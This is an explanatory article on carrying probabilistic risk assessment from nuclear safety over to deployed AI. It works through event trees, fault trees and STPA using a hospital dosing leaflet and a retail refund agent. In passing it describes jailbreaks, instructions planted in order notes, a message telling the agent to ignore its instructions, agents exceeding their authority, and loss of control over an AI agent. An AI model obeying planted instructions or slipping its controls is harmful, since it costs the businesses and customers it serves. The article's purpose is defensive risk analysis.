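# Initiating events and causal pathways to harm in deployed AI systems

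## What an initiating event is, and how the idea reached AI

An initiating event is the event from which a risk analysis starts. Engineers who study the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft pick such an event, such as a broken pipe, list the safeguards that could keep it from becoming a disaster, and estimate how often all of them would fail. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Researchers now want to apply it to AI systems already deployed to the public, and much of their difficulty starts with deciding what counts as an initiating event in such a system.

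An invented case shows the parts. A hospital uses a language model, an AI system that generates text, to write the dosing leaflet that each patient takes home. For months nothing goes wrong. Then the model writes a child's leaflet that gives ten times the right dose, worded as smoothly as all the others. The hospital's software checks every dose against a permitted range, but whoever set the range used adult figures, so the leaflet passes. A pharmacist at the end of a long shift signs it. The parents follow the leaflet, and the child ends up in intensive care.

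The hazard in this story is the model's standing role as a writer of dosing instructions that people act on. A hazard is a source of possible harm that does nothing until something sets it off. The initiating event is what sets it off, in this case the wrong leaflet. The range check and the pharmacist's signature are barriers, meaning anything that can stop the sequence. The harm is the bad outcome that somebody suffers, here the child's injury. The causal pathway is the ordered series of steps from the leaflet to the injury.

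### Why a hazard is different from an event

Unlike a hazard, an initiating event happens at a particular time, so it can be counted. In the hospital's case, the hazard is the model's ability to write dosing instructions, and each wrong dose it writes is an initiating event. If an audit finds 3 wrong doses in every 10,000 leaflets, and the hospital issues 20,000 leaflets a year, that makes 6 initiating events a year. If the range check misses one wrong dose in ten, and the pharmacist misses one in twenty of those that get past the check, the hospital should expect 0.03 injuries a year (6 × 0.1 × 0.05), or one in about 33 years.

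Only the first of those figures includes a unit of time. The other two are probabilities that apply once the event has happened. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warns that people wrongly use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably. An analyst who starts from a hazard has no frequency to multiply by the two probabilities.

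The NRC defines an initiating event as one that disturbs the normal running of the plant and "requires successful mitigation", meaning that the trouble grows unless a safeguard works. In the NRC's example, earthquakes in general are the hazard, and one earthquake of a given strength, say 0.3 g (three tenths of the acceleration of gravity), is a "hazard event". The initiating event is what that earthquake does to the plant, typically cutting off its electricity from the grid. After a weaker earthquake of 0.1 g, the initiating event is typically a milder one, in which the operators shut the reactor down by hand.

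The distinction also helps separate the possible remedies. The hospital could remove the hazard by going back to having people write the leaflets, make the event rarer with a more accurate model, or correct the range check and leave the model as it is. If an analysis doesn't separate these, the hospital can't use it to decide which remedy is worth paying for.

### Loss of coolant

The method arose because there had been too few reactor accidents to estimate their probability from experience. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, as Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but that record was too short to show that melts were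 very unlikely. The usual statistical upper limit it gives (at 95 per cent confidence) is about one melt in every 67 reactor-years, which is too high to reassure the public.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff led a team of 60 people who worked on the problem for three years. The NRC took over the work when it was created in January 1975 and published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. Since the team could not count meltdowns, it broke them into smaller failures, many of which it could count.

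The analysis began with two families of initiating events. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or some other part of the cooling system ruptures and leaks water. A transient is any other condition that forces the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. For each event, the analysts asked whether each safety system would work or fail, including the systems that stop the chain reaction, deliver emergency cooling to the core, and remove heat and radioactivity from the containment building. They recorded the answers in a branching diagram called an event tree. They used a second kind of diagram, the fault tree, to estimate each system's chance of failure from data on pumps, valves and operators' mistakes.

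Earlier safety analysis specified enough backup equipment to cope with a chosen accident and did not consider that the equipment might fail altogether. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability, as it explained in the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975). The approach may have an older British source. A reactor engineer who commented under Wellock's history claims to have drawn event trees in August 1968, and to have received a "polite but firm" brush-off after asking the NRC whether they had influenced the American study.

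The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, some 300 times lower than the limit that the operating record alone could support. The difference came entirely from the model. Across the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The executive summary compared an accident at any of those 100 plants that killed 1,000 or more people with a meteor striking an American population centre and killing as many, and put the chance of each at one in a million per year. A note beneath the charts gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five either way.

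Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also objected to the executive summary, which used "soothing tones" and left out how uncertain the numbers were. The NRC accepted the findings, disowned the summary and told its staff to use PRA with caution. Wellock describes the method as dead for the next two months.

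In March 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The initiating event was a transient, the loss of the main water supply to the plant's steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and operator error made the loss of coolant much worse. WASH-1400 had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important to licensing and inspection.

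People often say that Three Mile Island vindicated the study, and it did vindicate the list of initiating events. It fit less well with the headline estimate of a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year. Fewer than 100 American reactors ran during the three and a half years between the study and the accident, so on that estimate the chance of any core melt in that time was under 2 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the stated range, it was still under 9 per cent. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, and the team could have been unlucky. Still, the accident supported the practice of writing down initiating events and following them through, which is the part of the study most worth borrowing.

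The reactor analysts also had the advantage of knowing one event that every serious accident must involve. They conceded that they could not prove they had covered every important accident, but they gave a good reason for confidence: a large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts. They knew where the radioactivity was and understood the physics of melting, so they could start from melting fuel and trace the accident pathways from there.

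Completeness matters because of what the word "risk" came to mean. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to ask about a risk is to ask three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a likelihood *l* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

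R = {⟨s₁, l₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, l₂, x₂⟩, …}

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), each scenario starts with an initiating event. If analysts leave out an initiating event, they also leave out every scenario that starts with it. Their estimate of the total risk is then too low, and they can't detect the error from the arithmetic alone.

### Four examples for AI

The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit project, has made the most direct attempt to carry the method over. It released a first workbook for assessors in November 2024, and Wisakanto and colleagues set out the theory in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). On the project's website, in PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, CARMA explains that a traditional assessment often begins by assuming an initiating event, and offers four candidates for AI:

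- a hostile actor "jailbreaks" a system, which means getting it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and then uses it;
- somebody fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, and this changes its behaviour;
- the system makes a mistake about something important or hallucinates it, as in the hospital leaflet;
- the system's capabilities jump suddenly.

CARMA offers the four events as illustrations, introducing them with the words "this event might be". It does not claim that they are the most common, the worst or the only ones. Two obvious candidates are missing. One is an attacker planting instructions in a document for the model to read. The other is an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) exceeding its authority without being attacked.

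The four also differ in kind. A jailbreak or a hallucination happens during use, perhaps many times a day, and an assessor can count it from logs. Fine-tuning and a capability jump change the system itself. They may add a hazard or weaken a barrier, but no harm follows until somebody uses the altered system in a situation where the change matters. An assessor can still date these changes and trace what follows, but an annual frequency is much less informative for a change that may happen only once in a product's life.

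CARMA's own framework starts instead with the system's characteristics, such as what it can do and what it knows, and the parts of society it could damage. Assessors reason from both ends towards the middle because, according to CARMA, the exact pathways in between are often uncertain or unknowable. They produce bands of risk, whereas a reactor analyst would give point probabilities from failure records. That seems a fair response to the available evidence, but it loses some of the reactor method's persuasiveness because a band is hard to check against a count of events.

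In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the nuclear method transfers to AI without heavy adaptation. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can name most of the ways a system fails before it fails. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, by a logic that its developers cannot directly inspect, and its failures can be hard to notice, like a wrong dose in a fluently written leaflet. There is also no single event, comparable to fuel melting in a reactor, that harm must pass through.

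Attackers add a further difficulty. The NRC's glossary excludes "malevolent behavior" from its definition of human error, but hostile use is the first of CARMA's examples. Attackers, unlike pipes, also learn from failed attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing campaign in which the first 100 failed attempts shape the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent, with a constant chance of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

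The literature also uses these terms inconsistently. Touzet et al. define a hazard as "the source of risk", but later describe a scenario as running from "a single hazard (or initiating event)" to a concrete harm. CARMA writes that a capability could "initiate" a pathway, which a capability cannot do under the stricter usage. This inconsistency did not start with AI researchers. The American engineering standard for nuclear PRA, which the NRC quotes in its glossary, defines a hazard as "an event or a natural phenomenon".

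Treating a capability as the initiating event is a mistake because a developer can then measure the capability and believe that it has measured the risk. Touzet and colleagues themselves object to this, because capability scores are inputs to a risk model and don't yet measure the likelihood or size of any harm. It also matters what counts as one event. Their sample event tree opens with a company releasing a model that can write convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. That release happens once but may be followed by thousands of jailbreaks, so a probability calculated per release can't be used as a probability per jailbreak.

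### Who now asks for risk modelling

Lawmakers have begun to ask for this kind of analysis but have left the method to others. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.3 of the Code covers systemic risk modelling by providers of the most advanced models, those that fall under Article 55 of the Act. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 also calls for frontier developers to assess systemic risk and leaves most of the method open, as do the voluntary commitments that 16 AI developers made at the Seoul summit on AI safety.

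After a workshop with 22 experts, the same researchers reported in 2026 that there was no consensus on what the state of the art is. Under the rules as they describe them, a developer could write a compliant set of scenarios without naming an initiating event or estimating how often one occurs, and a regulator who found the scenarios inadequate would have no agreed standard to cite.

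## How analysts find the events that could start a harmful chain

The companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly look for hazards by asking experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic method. Researchers have proposed stricter searches, which can start from the system's characteristics, its attackers, past incidents, its parts, or the commands that pass between the parts. The starting point largely determines which events the analyst finds, and this is easiest to see by running every search on the same system.

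Suppose a retailer puts a language-model agent in charge of customer support. The agent chats with customers, reads their addresses and order histories, and can issue refunds of up to £100 on its own. Larger refunds need a human supervisor's approval. When a customer returns an item, the refund is due once the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The agent then sends a request to the payment system, which pays the customer and sends back a confirmation.

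### Starting from the system's characteristics

CARMA's taxonomy in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* sorts a system's characteristics, or "aspects", into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as plan or persuade. Domain knowledge covers risky subjects, such as software security. Affordances are the tools, access and settings that let the system act. Impact domains are what it can harm: individuals, society or the biosphere.

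The taxonomy has five levels: category, group, aspect, cluster of hazards and single hazard. For the refund agent, one path runs from affordances to operational affordances, then to tool accessibility, then to a cluster that an assessor might label "wrongful payments", and finally to the hazard that the agent can send a refund to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. CARMA aims for full coverage only at the top three levels. At the bottom two it supplies examples, and assessors have to add the hazards that fit their own system. Most of the retailer's work would therefore be at those two levels.

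This search produces hazards. Assessors identify the initiating event later, when they turn a hazard into a scenario that runs from that event through intermediate steps to a harm. The misdirected refund might start when a fraudster says her old card has expired and gives a new card number.

To find hazards, CARMA recommends bottleneck analysis. The assessor picks one aspect, raises it to the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that have become possible. For speed and scale, the assessor might suppose that the agent, which usually handles a few hundred chats a day, could handle 20,000 during a sale with the same skills, tools and £100 limit. That limit applies to each refund, and nothing limits the total. If an employee uploads a refund policy with a mistake that makes the agent overpay by £40 in every chat, the retailer loses £800,000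 in a day. The faulty upload is the initiating event, and the missing limit on the total is a gap that the retailer can close.

An assessor can also treat an impact domain as the bottleneck by assuming that the people around the agent are more vulnerable while the agent's skills stay the same. A leaked address is a nuisance for most customers, but it could be fatal for a woman hiding from a violent former partner. In her case, the initiating event is the partner posing as her and asking the agent where her last parcel went.

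Because bottleneck analysis changes one aspect at a time, assessors can miss harms that depend on two. CARMA therefore has them examine pairs as well. For example, an agent that can only read records might leak an address, and one that can only issue refunds might overpay, but an agent that can do both can look up a refund that someone else never claimed and pay it to the person in the chat. The taxonomy has ten groups of aspects, which make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. For sets of three or more, CARMA suggests collecting known and imagined threats instead of examining every combination.

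Assessors also look separately for harm from incompetence, where the system fails to do something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The refund agent causes harm from incompetence if it misreads a date and refuses a valid claim. If the retailer tunes it to keep refund costs down, it may become very good at talking customers out of money they are legally owed, which is harm from competence. The two can combine, as when a persuasive agent gets consumer law wrong and convinces a customer that she has no claim.

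CARMA expects competence to cause the larger harms and finds those harms harder to test for. Both points seem right for the refund agent. An accuracy test would catch the misread date, but a falling refund bill looks like success to the retailer.

### Starting from an attacker

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that CARMA's approach gives assessors a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. Their own method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, describes each scenario by an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). In their cyberattack example, they take the actors from a five-level scale, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. They take the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, such as finance and health care, and the vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in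 attacks, which gives 560 combinations in total.

Murray and colleagues narrow down the 560 scenarios because there are too many to model in detail. They favour combinations that are common in the historical record and remove implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They then pick the scenarios in which language models make the most difference, either by giving attackers new skills, letting them attack far more often, or making a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check these choices before anyone estimates probabilities.

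The retailer could make a smaller grid. Its actors might be an opportunistic customer, a fraud ring, a resentful employee and a stalker. The targets are the retailer's money, customers' store credit and customers' records. The vectors are lying to the agent, jailbreaking it, planting instructions in text it reads, and logging in with a stolen password. That makes 48 combinations (4 × 3 × 4). The retailer can quickly cross out many of them, such as those in which a stalker seeks store credit.

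One scenario that remains after screening is a fraud ring that falsely claims parcels never arrived. This lie is old, and the retailer probably has years of records on it. But fraudsters with their own language model can now send thousands of claims, each worded differently, so analysts keep the scenario because of its potential volume as well as its history.

Planted instructions are harder to judge from past incidents. A fraudster could type a command into the delivery notes of an order, and the agent might obey it. The retailer has no record of this from the years when people answered the messages, because a human clerk would have ignored the note. An analyst who keeps only scenarios with a precedent would therefore discard this one. Murray and colleagues deliberately add some novel scenarios for this reason, but how many to add is a matter of judgement.

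The grid has no obvious place for harm that nobody intends, such as the faulty refund policy. Murray and colleagues also want their method to cover loss of control, where the AI system could presumably count as the actor, but that still wouldn't account for a clerk's mistake. They don't claim to cover diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as disruption to the labour market.

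### Starting from past incidents

Records of real harm can supply events that neither a taxonomy nor a grid would suggest. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. Hoffmann's colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already traced the events from deployment to harm in more than 200 of these cases. Hoffmann identified six patterns in these cases, which she calls harm mechanisms.

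| Mechanism | What it could look like with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The retailer orders an agent that stalls valid claims until the deadline passes |
| AI misuse | A stalker uses the agent to find an address |
| Attacks on AI systems | A fraudster jailbreaks the agent and collects refunds |
| AI failures | The agent misreads a date and refuses a valid claim |
| Failures of human oversight | The supervisor approves every large refund that the agent recommends |
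| Integration harm | The agent works well, but the retailer closes its phone line and customers who can't use chat lose their refunds |

The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents to check whether the six mechanisms still applied. This test is fairly easy to pass, because categories as broad as "AI failures" can fit almost any incident. The individual cases may be more useful to the retailer than the categories.

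In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for people with disabilities mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. It miscalculated the hours for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the code. The retailer's agent could apply a wrong rule to one type of product unnoticed for just as long, because each customer would see only one refusal.

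Another case involved an English test that people took to get British visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to take the test, and the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas on that evidence. If the retailer's supervisor approves refunds as readily, the approval step will stop few improper ones.

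Only some of the six mechanisms are initiating events. An AI failure or an attack happens at a particular time and can start a sequence. A failure of human oversight is usually a failed barrier, and an integration harm may have no date other than the launch day. The retailer should therefore use each mechanism as a prompt to work out what the initiating event would be.

The retailer also can't use the database to estimate how often events occur. Hoffmann warns that the journalists who supply its reports favour dramatic incidents and topics already in the news, so integration harms are probably underreported. Some entries cover a single harm and others combine many. Harms without a distinct incident, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, hardly appear. Newspapers are unlikely to report a £40 refund sent to the wrong person, so the retailer would learn more about rates from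 its own complaints and disputed card payments.

Hoffmann also concludes that, as of October 2025, the risk of harm had correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involved simple single-purpose systems. This gives analysts a good reason not to look only at capabilities when they search for initiating events, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can do more than the systems in the recorded incidents.

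### Starting from the parts, or from the commands between them

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method. The analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down how each part could fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For the refund agent, this quickly yields usable events. The order database returns an out-of-date record, so the agent refunds something twice. The warehouse scanner misses a parcel, so the agent refuses a refund that is due. The approval queue loses a request, so a customer waits for weeks.

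The analysis becomes much less informative when it reaches the language model, because the failure mode "gives a wrong answer" covers nearly everything that could go wrong. As *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains, an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with failure rates of their own.

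FMEA also misses harm that occurs when no part has failed. Suppose the payment system takes 40 seconds to confirm a refund on a busy day, as its specification allows. The agent's software waits 30 seconds, also as specified, and then reports that no confirmation has arrived. The agent has instructions to make sure customers get their money, so it sends the request again. The customer receives two refunds, even though every part worked as designed.

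System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding harm of this kind. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Analysts who use STPA regard an accident as a failure to control the system, whether or not something broke. They work in four stages:

1. They name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Leveson uses "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, such as the agent paying out money that nobody is owed.
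2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command and work out how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons why somebody or something would give the unsafe command.

In the third stage, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The agent might fail to issue a refund that is due. It might issue one that isn't due, as with the double payment. It might issue one at the wrong time, for instance before the warehouse has scanned the parcel. Finally, a command might stop too soon or last too long. This doesn't apply to a refund, which is over at once, but the agent could lift a security hold on a customer's account too early or leave it in place for a month.

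The analyst finds the double payment in the fourth stage, when examining what the agent relies on to decide whether to repeat a request. The agent relies on a confirmation, so the analyst checks whether the confirmation could arrive late. FMEA doesn't prompt this check, because a confirmation that arrives after 40 seconds isn't a failure.

Mylius applied STPA to a frontier AI system, an agent doing research inside an AI company, and concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This shows that the method can be used on such a system, but it is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than another careful method would. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is encouraging,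 but that judgement was made in hindsight, and the service wasn't an AI model.

STPA still depends on what the analyst puts in the diagram. If it shows customers only as people who send requests, the analyst may never think of the stalker. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) partly addresses this with AI-specific prompts that help analysts look for causes. STPA also doesn't estimate how often events occur. In the third stage, analysts ignore whether a safeguard already exists, so they can end up with a long list that mixes trivial and serious commands.

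### Whether there is a first event

STPA doesn't use initiating events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson objects that the choice of a first event is arbitrary, because every event has earlier causes that an analyst could add to the chain. Investigators tend to stop where their information runs out, or at an event that looks familiar or has an obvious remedy. The event they stop at is often a mistake by the operator closest to the accident, who then gets the blame.

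The double refund supports her point. Just before the second payment, the agent repeated its request, and before that, the payment system slowed down under the traffic of a sale. Earlier, an engineer had set the waiting time to 30 seconds, a manager had cancelled the test that would have exposed the problem, and the directors had insisted on a launch before Christmas. The same facts lead to different conclusions depending on where the analysis starts. If it starts with the repeated request, the model seems to be at fault and the obvious remedy is another line in its instructions, but if it starts with the cancelled test, the manager is at fault.

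Analysts who use probabilistic risk assessment reply that counting needs a cut-off. Murray and colleagues, for example, calculate risk by multiplying how often a sequence starts by how likely it is to run to the end and by how much harm it does. Suppose the retailer's logs show 200 repeated requests a month, each of which would pay a customer twice, and a nightly check catches nine in ten of them. The retailer should expect 20 double payments a month. It can't do a similar calculation starting from the directors' decision, because that happened only once.

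Analysts can base the cut-off on the NRC's definition of an initiating event as one that a safeguard must deal with. Repeated requests meet this definition because the nightly check deals with them. No safeguard responds to a decision to launch early, so analysts can record that decision as a reason repeated requests are common, rather than as an initiating event.

I think this rule works well for deciding where the retailer should start its sum, but it doesn't help determine who should have acted differently. If managers use the risk analysis to assign responsibility, Leveson's objection applies in full.

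Her objection also partly applies to the arithmetic. Suppose Christmas traffic raises the number of repeated requests to 1,000 a month and delays the nightly check, which then has time to catch only half of them. The result is 500 double payments. An analyst who never asks why requests repeat will expect only 100, because they will miss that the traffic also made the check less effective.

### Whether the list is complete

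None of these methods proves that its list is complete. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* acknowledges that its framework can't fully deal with unknown unknowns, the risks that nobody has noticed or would understand. Assessors decide for themselves when they have searched enough and write down why. Murray and colleagues say their method is designed to map all possible scenarios, but also that the space is vast and that not every scenario can or need be modelled. Their grid holds every combination of the entries on three lists, but it omits any attacker who isn't on the list of actors. Published standards offer limited help because most AI-specific ones predate today's general-purpose systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

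A structured search is most useful for risks that people understand but haven't noticed in their own system. For example, many payment engineers know that confirmations can arrive late, but the retailer may never have asked any of them. CARMA calls such risks "unknown knowns" and distinguishes them from "known unknowns", such as a future jump in capability, which analysts can expect without knowing what form it will take.

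After listing events by working forwards from the agent's characteristics, the retailer can check the list by starting from a harm, such as a customer's address reaching a stalker, and working backwards through everything that could cause it. Any route that isn't on the list shows that the list is incomplete.

Another check is to have two teams search separately and compare the results. Software engineers have used this idea to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose one team finds 20 possible events and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's events. If it has also found half of all the events, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing.

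The estimate is reliable only if the teams find events independently. Both will find the obvious events and may overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. CARMA warns that assessors can share gaps in knowledge even when they use different methods. The retailer should therefore treat five as a minimum.

No search finds every event, so analysts also prepare to revise the list. CARMA advises leaving a margin in the risk estimate and monitoring the system in use. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update or the discovery of a new exploit, and name a person responsible for starting it.

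The retailer can also protect itself against some events that nobody has listed. The agent can pay out money only through the payment system, so every wrongful refund has to pass through it, much as a large release from a reactor has to start with melting fuel. If the retailer caps the agent's total refunds at £5,000 a day and the cap works, it can lose at most £5,000 a day through wrongful refunds, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a faulty policy or something neither team thought of. The cap doesn't protect the woman whose address the agent gives away, or the customer who believes the agent when it wrongly tells her that she has no claim.

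## How an event is followed through safeguards to harm

Once the retailer has listed its initiating events, it can estimate how often each one will get past its safeguards. Analysts usually do this with an event tree, the branching diagram from the reactor study. The tree splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. The retailer's figures below are invented.

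### Building an event tree

Suppose that customers manipulate the support agent 50 times a year into requesting a refund that they aren't owed. The tree covers only refunds of up to £100, which the agent can issue without a supervisor. Three barriers stand between such a request and the money:

- An output filter scans what the agent is about to send and blocks requests that show signs of manipulation. It misses 10 per cent of them.
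- A permission limit in the payment system rejects any refund for an order with no returned parcel on record. It fails 20 per cent of the time, because some fraudsters send back an empty box.
- A reviewer reads through the day's refunds each evening and can cancel any of them before the bank sends the money. She misses 30 per cent of the wrongful ones.

The analyst ends a branch once one barrier has stopped the refund, because the later barriers then make no difference. Three barriers that can each work or fail therefore give four endings instead of eight.

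| Ending | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the request | 50 × 0.9 | 45 |
| The filter misses it, but the payment system rejects it | 50 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 4 |
| Both of those fail, but the reviewer cancels the refund | 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All three fail and the retailer pays | 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.3 |

The four results add up to 50, which confirms that no branch is missing. The last one, 0.3 a year, means one wrongful payment about every three years and four months. The general formula for three barriers is:

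F = f × P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁, B₂)

Here *f* is how many times a year the initiating event happens, *F* is how many times a year it ends in harm, and P(B₁) is the probability that the first barrier fails against that event. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B₂ | B₁) is the probability that the second barrier fails when the first has failed.

The figure for *f* has to count the events that reach the first barrier in the calculation. If the retailer counted the 2,000 attempts at manipulation a year instead of the 50 that succeed, it would have to include the agent's own resistance, which stops 97.5 per cent of attempts, as the first barrier. Otherwise the result would be 40 times too high.

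Multiplying the barriers' average failure rates, without the conditions after the vertical bars, can understate the risk because an event that gets past one barrier may be more likely to get past the next. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. In the retailer's case, the filter probably catches crude manipulations, such as a message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions. The ones it misses are likely to be well-written lies that look like ordinary complaints, which could fool the reviewer too. If she misses 90 per cent of them, the retailer should expect 0.9 wrongful payments a year (50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9), three times the earlier figure.

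A fair test of the reviewer might not reveal this. Suppose the retailer tests her on a representative sample of all manipulated requests, a tenth of which the filter would have missed. If she misses 90 per cent of that tenth and about 23 per cent of the rest, she misses 30 per cent overall. That figure is correct for the whole sample, but the tree should use her miss rate for requests that get past the filter, which is 90 per cent.

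### The same barriers against a different event

Suppose the agent also mistakenly tells customers that they are due a refund 20,000 times a year, and submits a request each time. These requests go to the same three barriers, but the results differ.

| | Manipulation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 50 | 20,000 |
| Filter misses | 10% | 100% |
| Permission limit fails | 20% | 1% |
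| Reviewer misses | 30% | 30% |
| Wrongful payments a year | 0.3 | 60 |

The filter misses every wrong answer because it checks for signs of manipulation, and there are none. The permission limit works much better than before because most of these customers haven't sent anything back, so the payment system has no parcel on record and rejects the refund. A fraudster, by contrast, may have posted an empty box to satisfy that rule.

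A wrong answer is half as likely as a manipulation to end in a wrongful payment (0.3 per cent against 0.6 per cent), but wrong answers are 400 times as common, so they cause 200 times as many wrongful payments. Halving the filter's miss rate would prevent one wrongful payment every six or seven years, while halving the reviewer's miss rate would prevent about 30 a year.

A barrier's strength therefore depends on the event. A supplier's claim that a filter "stops 90 per cent of harmful outputs" may be accurate for jailbreaks, but the retailer can't use that figure in the tree for wrong answers.

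### Working backwards from the harm

An event tree covers only what follows from an event the analyst has already thought of. A fault tree instead starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile.

Suppose the unwanted outcome is that the retailer pays an unauthorised refund. The analyst writes this at the top of the fault tree and asks what could directly cause it. A manipulated request or a wrong answer could get through, or a fraudster could steal a supervisor's password and approve the refund. Any one of these three is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. For a manipulated request to get through, the manipulation must succeed and all three barriers must fail, so the analyst joins those four events with an AND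 gate.

The analyst can then read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the outcome:

1. Manipulation succeeds, the filter misses it, the permission limit fails and the reviewer misses it.
2. The agent gives a wrong answer, the permission limit fails and the reviewer misses it.
3. A fraudster steals a supervisor's password.

If "the filter misses it" were added to the second set, the set would still describe a way for the retailer to lose money, but it would no longer be minimal, because the filter never stops wrong answers.

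The third set contains only one failure because the reviewer skips refunds that a supervisor has already approved, and the payment system accepts a supervisor's statement as proof that a parcel came back. Neither of the retailer's event trees includes this route, since both begin with the agent. Adding supervisors' refunds to the evening review might be enough to fix this.

A cut set with few events isn't necessarily the most likely one. If fraudsters steal a supervisor's password once in 20 years, that route leads to 0.05 unauthorised refunds a year, compared with 60 from wrong answers. But a thief with a supervisor's access could take far more than £100, so the retailer should compare losses as well as counts.

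Analysts can find cut sets without numbers, which is one reason to draw a fault tree even when the data are poor. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation of a mission's probability of success gave an unacceptably low result, which discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Weak data are a reason to doubt a low figure, but the routes to failure shown in a fault tree may still be right.

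The retailer can also use a fault tree, as the reactor analysts did, to find the probability for one branch of an event tree. Suppose the permission limit fails if the fraudster sent an empty box, which happens in 15 per cent of cases, or if the parcel record is wrong, which happens in 6 per cent. If the two causes are independent, the OR gate gives 0.15 + 0.06 − (0.15 × 0.06), or about 20 per cent. The subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both happen. For an AND gate with independent causes, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

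### Joining the two in a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left, such as limits on computing power, prevent the event, and barriers on the right, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown, limit the damage.

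The retailer could put "a wrongful request reaches the payment system" in the middle, with the filter on the left and the permission limit and the reviewer on the right. Managers could then see on one page which barriers prevent the request and which respond to it afterwards, and they might notice that nothing on the left deals with wrong answers.

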